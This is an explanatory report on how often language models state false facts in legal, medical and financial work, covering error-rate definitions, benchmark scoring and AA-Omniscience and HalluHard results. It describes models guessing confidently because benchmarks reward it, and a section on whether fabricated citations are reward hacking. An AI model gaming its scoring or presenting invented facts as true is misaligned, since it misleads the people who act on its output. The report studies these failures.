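# How often language models state false facts in high-stakes work, and why hurried reviewers miss them

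## What counts as a hallucinated claim, and how error rates are counted

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Lawyers, doctors, analysts and civil servants now use them to draft documents that other people act on. Most of what the models write in such work is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false parts are worded as confidently as the rest.

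A six-page legal memo on whether a supplier may cancel a contract might state the rule correctly, apply it sensibly to the facts and cite nine court decisions, eight of which exist and support the point. The ninth might have a plausible name, court, year and page number, but no court ever decided it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists real errors of this sort: invented citations in legal filings, a transcription system that added made-up content to records of medical conversations, and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences.

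The ninth decision in the memo is what is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". That definition fits the memo, but it leaves out true statements that aren't supported by the documents a model is working from. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates *factuality*, which is agreement with the real world, from *faithfulness*, which is agreement with a given source, and points out that an unfaithful statement may be true. Researchers have not settled which of the two failures the word should cover. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the definition shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the choice of definition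 affects what a test measures. A definition broad enough for professional work covers both failures. Under it, a hallucinated claim is a statement that a model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the source it relies on.

Intent plays no part in whether a claim counts as hallucinated. Shao uses this to distinguish hallucinations from human misinformation, which researchers study in terms of bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive. Asking what the writer stands to gain therefore won't help a reader spot a hallucination.

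### Kinds of error

The invented decision is the simplest type of hallucination, a wholly made-up fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of Kalai's dissertation, the chatbot gave three titles, none of them correct. Some papers, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, reserve the narrower term *confabulation* for arbitrary answers like these, which may change from one attempt to the next.

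A model can also cite a real source and misdescribe it. For example, it may cite a court decision that exists but reached the opposite result. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes misattributing a fact from inventing one and describes invention as more common. Misdescription is probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who searches a database for the case will find it.

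A model working from a document can contradict it. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of the article claims that the agency rejected it. The technical literature calls this an *intrinsic* hallucination. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the document neither supports nor refutes, such as a line in the same summary about China testing a COVID-19 vaccine. China did test such vaccines, but the line still counts as a hallucinated claim because readers will assume it came from the article.

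According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), contradictions are often easier to detect than additions because the checker can compare the output with the source text, whereas checking additions often requires outside knowledge. The same paper points out that what counts as a hallucination depends on the task. Background that would improve a briefing note does not belong in a summary of a patient's record.

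Omissions do not count as hallucinated claims. A hospital discharge summary that lists a patient's drugs correctly but leaves out a penicillin allergy contains no false statement. The omission may well be the most dangerous error in the document, but it does not add to the hallucination count, and a reviewer who checks the summary sentence by sentence will find every sentence correct.

### Sources, abstention and stakes

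In closed-book use, a model answers from its training alone, without search or supplied documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *AA-Omniscience*, using 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and business, and instructed them to answer only when confident. In source-supplied use, the model receives documents or search results with the question and is supposed to follow them. This helps only to the extent that the documents are accurate. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview (the generated summary in its search results) cited an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

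A model may also abstain, meaning that it admits ignorance or gives no specific answer. How readily it abstains depends partly on the wording of the request. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the company's models tried to answer questions about images after the images had been removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time when the prompt was lenient about format and 88.8% of the time when it set strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did so about 34% of the time in both conditions. A professional template that requires a number in a box may well have a similar effect.

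Sensible abstention requires calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of weather forecasting, where rain should follow in 30% of the cases for which a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance. Calibration is separate from knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate its chance of being right.

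Whether a 70% chance of being right is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues express this as an error penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 99% with a penalty of 99. Kalai and colleagues give a made-up expansion of an acronym as an example of a minor error, and a hallucination about how much weight an elevator can carry as an example of a serious one.

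A high-stakes task is one in which a wrong answer does far more harm than "I don't know". Test designers usually use subject matter as a proxy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for instance, applies the label "high stakes" to a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The proxy is reasonable but imprecise. It can include a question about the year a bank opened, where an error usually does little harm, and miss one about the load rating in an engineer's note, where an error can do a great deal.

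### Three denominators

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its wrong answers make up 10% of all questions, 12.5% of the 80 it answered, and 33% of the 30 it did not answer correctly. All three figures are accurate, and a report could present any of them as the model's hallucination rate.

The model answers 10% of all questions falsely, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use it at all. Of the answers it gives, 12.5% are false, which is more relevant to someone who already has an answer to review. When the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 33% of the time and otherwise abstains. *Error rate* ordinarily means the share of all questions answered falsely, but *hallucination rate* has no standard meaning. OpenAI has used it for that same share, while Jackson and colleagues divide by the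 number of questions not answered correctly, including those with partly correct answers.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of questions it answers wrongly. Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 49% of the whole test wrongly, rather than the four out of five that a hasty reader might assume.

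The table compares the invented example with two older OpenAI models. OpenAI published both models' results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, in 2025.

| | Right / wrong / abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 / 26 / 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
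| o4-mini | 24 / 75 / 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |

o4-mini's error rate is almost three times gpt-5-thinking-mini's when errors are counted as a share of all questions. As a share of answers given, the rates are closer, at 76% and 54%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it did answer. In the last column, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same rate as the invented model, even though the invented model got more than three times as many questions right. A hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience sense therefore doesn't measure how much a model knows.

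Some tests change both the definition of an error and the denominator of the error rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as any answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. One of its tests withholds all supporting evidence from 100 questions, so every answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers long answers written with web access, five models got between 0.6% and 5.7% of their claims wrong. One of the five is o4-mini, which had the 75% error rate on SimpleQA. The model was the same in both tests, but the questions, the access to the web and the unit of counting were different. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested on conversations that users had flagged for factual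 errors, and warned that the resulting error rates should be much higher than in everyday use. Error rates also depend on the grader. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it said that other models had looked for the errors, and that those models "may make errors themselves".

### From claims to documents

Professionals sign whole documents, which contain many claims. Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of such reports contain at least one false claim.

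Length can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If the chance of error per claim falls from 2% to 1.5% while the report grows from 40 claims to 53, the share of reports with a false claim stays at 55%. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. The newsletter karozieminski, drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reported that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than its predecessor's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake because they contained more facts.

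The 55% figure assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors cluster. Kalai and colleagues show that models make errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training data, and rarely on well-documented facts such as the capitals of countries. A memo on a minor tribunal contains more of these thinly documented details than a memo on a famous statute. One error can also lead to others. If a memo cites a decision that never happened, the judge, the date and the quoted passage are false too. Similarly, misreading a column in a table can make every figure drawn from it wrong.

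The share of documents containing an error depends heavily on how false claims cluster. In 1,000 reports of 40 claims each, a 2% claim-level rate means 800 false claims. These would affect 800 reports if each fell in a different one, 200 if they fell four to a report, and only 20 if they filled whole reports. A claim-level rate of 2% is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 80% of documents containing an error. When errors cluster, a reviewer who finds one false claim has good reason to distrust the claims near it.

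Published figures rarely show how strongly errors cluster within responses. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims made by the model o3 were incorrect, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Its responses averaged 7.7 correct claims. If errors were independent and all responses were the same length, roughly 70% of responses would have contained an incorrect claim. Part of the gap may come from clustering, and part may come from the 22.0% figure leaving out responses with only minor errors. OpenAI's 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 count responses with any factual error, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

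### Terms for checking

Verifying a claim means checking it against an independent source. Judging that it sounds right is not verification, and neither is asking the same model whether it is sure.

A reviewer can miss a false claim or flag a true one. The miss rate is the share of false claims the reviewer misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims the reviewer flags as false. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer flags one false claim and three true ones. The miss rate is 50%, and the false alarm rate is three out of 38, or about 8%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a reviewer who approves the entire report unread is right about 38 of the 40 claims, or 95%, but has a miss rate of 100%.

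Time pressure can come from a deadline, a queue of other items, or reviewers rushing themselves when nobody is waiting. In each case, the reviewer spends less time than it would take to verify every claim. At five minutes per claim, a 40-claim report takes three hours and twenty minutes to verify.

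## Theory: why models guess, and which facts they get wrong

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions usefully and make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to hallucinations even when the documents contain no errors, and that hallucinations survive post-training because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. They prove theorems about pretraining, but their account of post-training rests on how benchmarks award points and on an experiment with four models.

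### Writing valid text and recognising it

OpenAI illustrates the pretraining argument with photos of pets. Given millions of labelled photos, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to label each photo with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture shows the date. A language model can likewise learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from wrong ones, and therefore can't reliably write it.

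Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality. They take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and they assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 states that, for any base model,

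error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that its probabilities sort wrongly. The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text. With a misclassification rate of 10%, a ratio of 1% and a δ of 2%, at least 17% of what the model writes is false.

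The factor of two comes from the design of the test. The model writes each error above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Valid statements below the cut-off lead to errors less directly. Suppose they account for 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also put about 20% of its own output below the cut-off. The valid statements there are too few and too improbable to make up more than a small part of that output, so errors make up nearly all of it, or about twice the 10%.

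Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the statements above the cut-off too much probability overall, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, so a fully optimised model has no such gap. OpenAI's 2025 preprint reprints a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, but matched it less well afterwards.

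The inequality has to hold even for models that never make errors. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through several cases in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. A model that always outputs "I don't know" is so badly calibrated that δ is close to 1 and cancels the rest of the bound. A model that picks at random from a complete list of valid statements has a δ of zero, but it also classifies every statement correctly. A base model can therefore avoid errors by having complete knowledge or by being miscalibrated, but ordinary pretraining produces neither.

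### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 leaves open how often a model will misclassify statements. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

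Singletons matter because their share indicates how much is missing from the training data, even though the model has seen each of those birthdays and might remember it. Alan Turing devised the estimator behind this reasoning. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the data.

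No training method can recover those missing birthdays. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that an answer absent from the training data had no influence on the model, so one can imagine someone drawing it at random after training has finished. Any classifier then does no better than chance on the missing facts and misclassifies half the test items about them. Theorem 1 doubles that half, which brings the error rate up to the whole missing share. The full result holds with 99% probability:

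error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays and 100 million examples, the first two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in a calibrated model. With only a million examples, the second correction is about 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

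The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote that text, but the facts it hasn't learned may differ from the facts they didn't know.

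### Where errors should fall in professional work

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts in any field. In law, medicine and finance, it implies that errors should cluster in dates, figures, names and section numbers, because these details often appear in few documents, while the general explanation around them should be mostly right. Thousands of documents explain in much the same terms when a party may cancel a contract, but the date of a minor tribunal's decision, the paragraph that contains the key passage and the sum awarded may appear in only one. Many texts give the usual dose of a common drug, but few repeat the dropout figure from a small trial.

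According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. The paper highlights health care and law as concerns because rare terms are common in both and users often rely on models for expertise they lack. In its tests, models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones.

Models can get a rare fact right if it follows a pattern. The sum of two unusual numbers may never have appeared in the training data, but the rules of addition determine it. Models can also fail even when a pattern exists. In OpenAI's preprint, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in chunks rather than single letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and got it right.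 Errors in the training text and questions unlike anything in it also cause mistakes. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum error rate for base models, and other failures can push the actual rate well above it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to published work are a harder case for the theory. A work's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in the reference lists of other papers, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, including in published papers. Kalai and colleagues reply that the minimum error rate can be low while the actual rate is high, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but then the singleton rate doesn't explain one of the errors that lawyers and researchers have most reason to worry about.

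### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

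"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing factual errors might earn 5 or 6.

The SimpleQA results in the previous section show that accuracy scores can hide a large difference in the number of wrong answers. o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a full point deducted, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

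When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison themselves, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini 20.6%. They then told both models never to abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% of all questions to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining where it should, even though abstaining ranked it below o4-mini on accuracy.

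Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so scores that reward guessing can lead to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues don't train the same model under two scoring systems to test this effect. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing the problem to tests the whole industry uses. Training itself may also reward confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on those ratings learn to produce such answers.

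*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to testing the role of post-training. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses in advance and put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the registered one.

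This may help with the puzzle about references, since it suggests that much of the trouble comes from post-training and from the request itself. It doesn't establish that rewards for guessing are the cause. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models have learned to follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked. Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, a lawyer who asks a model to add authorities to a draft may raise the risk of invented ones.

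### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for a wrong answer to the questions in existing benchmarks. They call this an open rubric. In their experiment, they replaced the error penalty *L* with an equivalent reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention *t*, where *t* is the threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) from the previous section. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error.

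Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models released in 2025. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

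| | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

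(*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the experiment's code, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.)

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly, which the check reduces from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removes about two thirds of these errors. When the rule is stated, the check improves the score at every penalty.

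When the stated penalty was zero, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The small gains in the third column therefore come from having a second attempt, which slightly weakens the comparison. The experiment also didn't involve training any model under an open rubric, so it shows that the scoring would favour a known safeguard, but not whether models trained this way would hallucinate less.

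Without the check, stating the penalty still helped, as the second and fourth columns show, but all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they overestimated how often they would be right.

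Two other papers look at the same weakness. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models arithmetic, medical and science questions with an "I don't know" option and penalties of up to 100 points, in a study it calls "penalty-blind". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) used the template from Kalai and colleagues to give a range of open models confidence thresholds from 50% to 99%. As its title suggests, a model that abstains more often may not be abstaining at the threshold it was given. A professional who adds "answer only if you are 95% sure" to a prompt shouldn't assume that 95% of the answers will be right.

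Kalai and colleagues ran these queries in February 2026, so newer models may score quite differently. The incentive to guess doesn't depend on the model and will persist wherever developers rank models on accuracy alone.

### Tests, objections and ways out

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provides the most direct test of the singleton prediction. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50% of the output. A singleton rate of 20% therefore corresponds to about 10% false statements, not 20%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton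 rate. They also found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so the 20% example is better read as a guide to direction than as a forecast.

The researchers saw an effect in the same direction in small language models trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. The theorem also implies that a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors, and they tested this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by about 40% in T5-small. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%. These models are tiny by current standards. The journal's listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", share initials and affiliations with two of the theorem's authors, so this isn't a fully independent test.

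Whatever its exact size, the bound applies to calibrated base models, and professionals don't use base models. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states the same condition explicitly in its claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate if enough facts are missing from its training data, at roughly the rate at which they are missing. Post-training can break the calibration. OpenAI's preprint shows that hallucination isn't inevitable with the example of a system that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would be of little use for drafting a memo.

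*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining. It only computes the next piece of text, so incentives can change the style of what it writes but can't remove the need to generate something. This is a fair warning against picturing a model that knows it is bluffing, but it does less to weaken the argument about incentives, which requires only that training can make a model more or less likely to write "I don't know". The difference between gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate and o4-mini's 1% suggests that it can. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate also fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when only the instructions changed.

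Retrieval can also help, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to have seen it in training. A good legal database could supply the dates and paragraph numbers that, according to the theory, models are likely to get wrong. But some facts will still be missing, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful, or finds the right document without the needed detail. According to OpenAI's preprint, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess in those cases, just as it does for a model without search.

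## Question-and-answer tests without sources

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the closed-book test AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test measures both how much models know and how often they guess. Most of the correct answers are dates, names, numbers or places, the details that models should get wrong most often if the theory is right.

### How AA-Omniscience works

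The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to draft the questions from authoritative sources and to revise or discard ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested the questions' difficulty on models from many companies.

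The model being tested receives the topic and the question and must reply with only the answer. The instructions tell it to say clearly when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then compares the reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

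The grader's instructions include a legal example about which county contained the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a real 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The incorrect reply gets only one word wrong, naming Polk County instead of Faulkner County.

The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a correct answer adds (an error penalty of 1), while partial answers and abstentions count as zero. A program that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested at launch.

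Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at launch, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered slightly more correctly, 39%, but its 81% hallucination rate brought its net score down to about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it abstained far more often.

### The current scores

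Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that models now answer too reliably for the results to distinguish one model from another. It also removed the 600 questions it had made public, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions and uses a different grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so the rise in the top score since launch probably understates how much models have improved.

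As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. It abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Because the published scores are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

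Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at about 4%. Argon is much less accurate than Fable 5.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly, while Carbon at high effort answers 58% correctly with a hallucination rate of 11%. Argon gives wrong answers to about 2% of all questions, but it leaves about half of all questions unanswered or only partly answered.

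The table compares four models on version 1.1. The shares of wrong answers, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, and Opus 5.5's accuracy are derived from the published figures. The last two columns show what each model would score with the higher penalties from Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

| | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at penalty 3 | Score at penalty 9 |
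|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 leads clearly when each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. It is level with the two Gemini models when a wrong answer cancels out three, and it scores well below zero when a wrong answer cancels out nine, where Argon comes first. A lawyer who will look up every answer anyway may prefer Fable 5.2, because it gives the right answer more often. Argon is probably the better choice for someone who can't check the answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.2, because the instructions didn't mention these penalties and it might have abstained more if they had.

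Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 but has a higher hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong, but it gives wrong answers to a slightly larger share of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer.

### Knowledge and abstention

How much a model knows and how readily it abstains are separate traits, and a developer can change one without much effect on the other. On the original questions, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy was 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. That implies it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. In September 2026, shortly before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* gave Argon an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, which means it answered about 7.5% of the questions wrongly.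 Argon was no more accurate than Google's older model, but it gave less than a fifth as many wrong answers.

Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. This fits the theory that a larger memory helps with rare facts, while the tendency to guess comes from later training.

Rankings also differ by field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A hospital and a law firm could therefore have good reason to pick different models.

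The test doesn't show whether models make more errors in law than in health. Artificial Analysis scales each field's published scores to the best and worst models in that field, so the scores show which models lead in law but not how hard the legal questions are. Comparisons between topics are imprecise because the 3,000 questions are spread over 42 topics, or about 70 per topic on average. An error rate of 12% measured on 70 questions has a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points.

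### Longer answers and conversations

Professionals ask for an explanation with references more often than for a single date, and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and computer code. Another model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three rounds. Each request included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

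For law, medicine and research, a judging model picked out the cited claims, searched for the sources and read their full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as described or didn't fully support the claim. For coding, it instead measured the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation command.

The table shows the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025, first without web search and then with it.

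| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered both models' rates substantially in medicine and research. In law, it lowered Opus 4.5's rate by about 12 points but did not lower GPT-5.2's. The rates without search partly reflect the request, since a model that must cite sources from memory can do little except reconstruct them. Naboulsi's results on requests for citations suggest the same.

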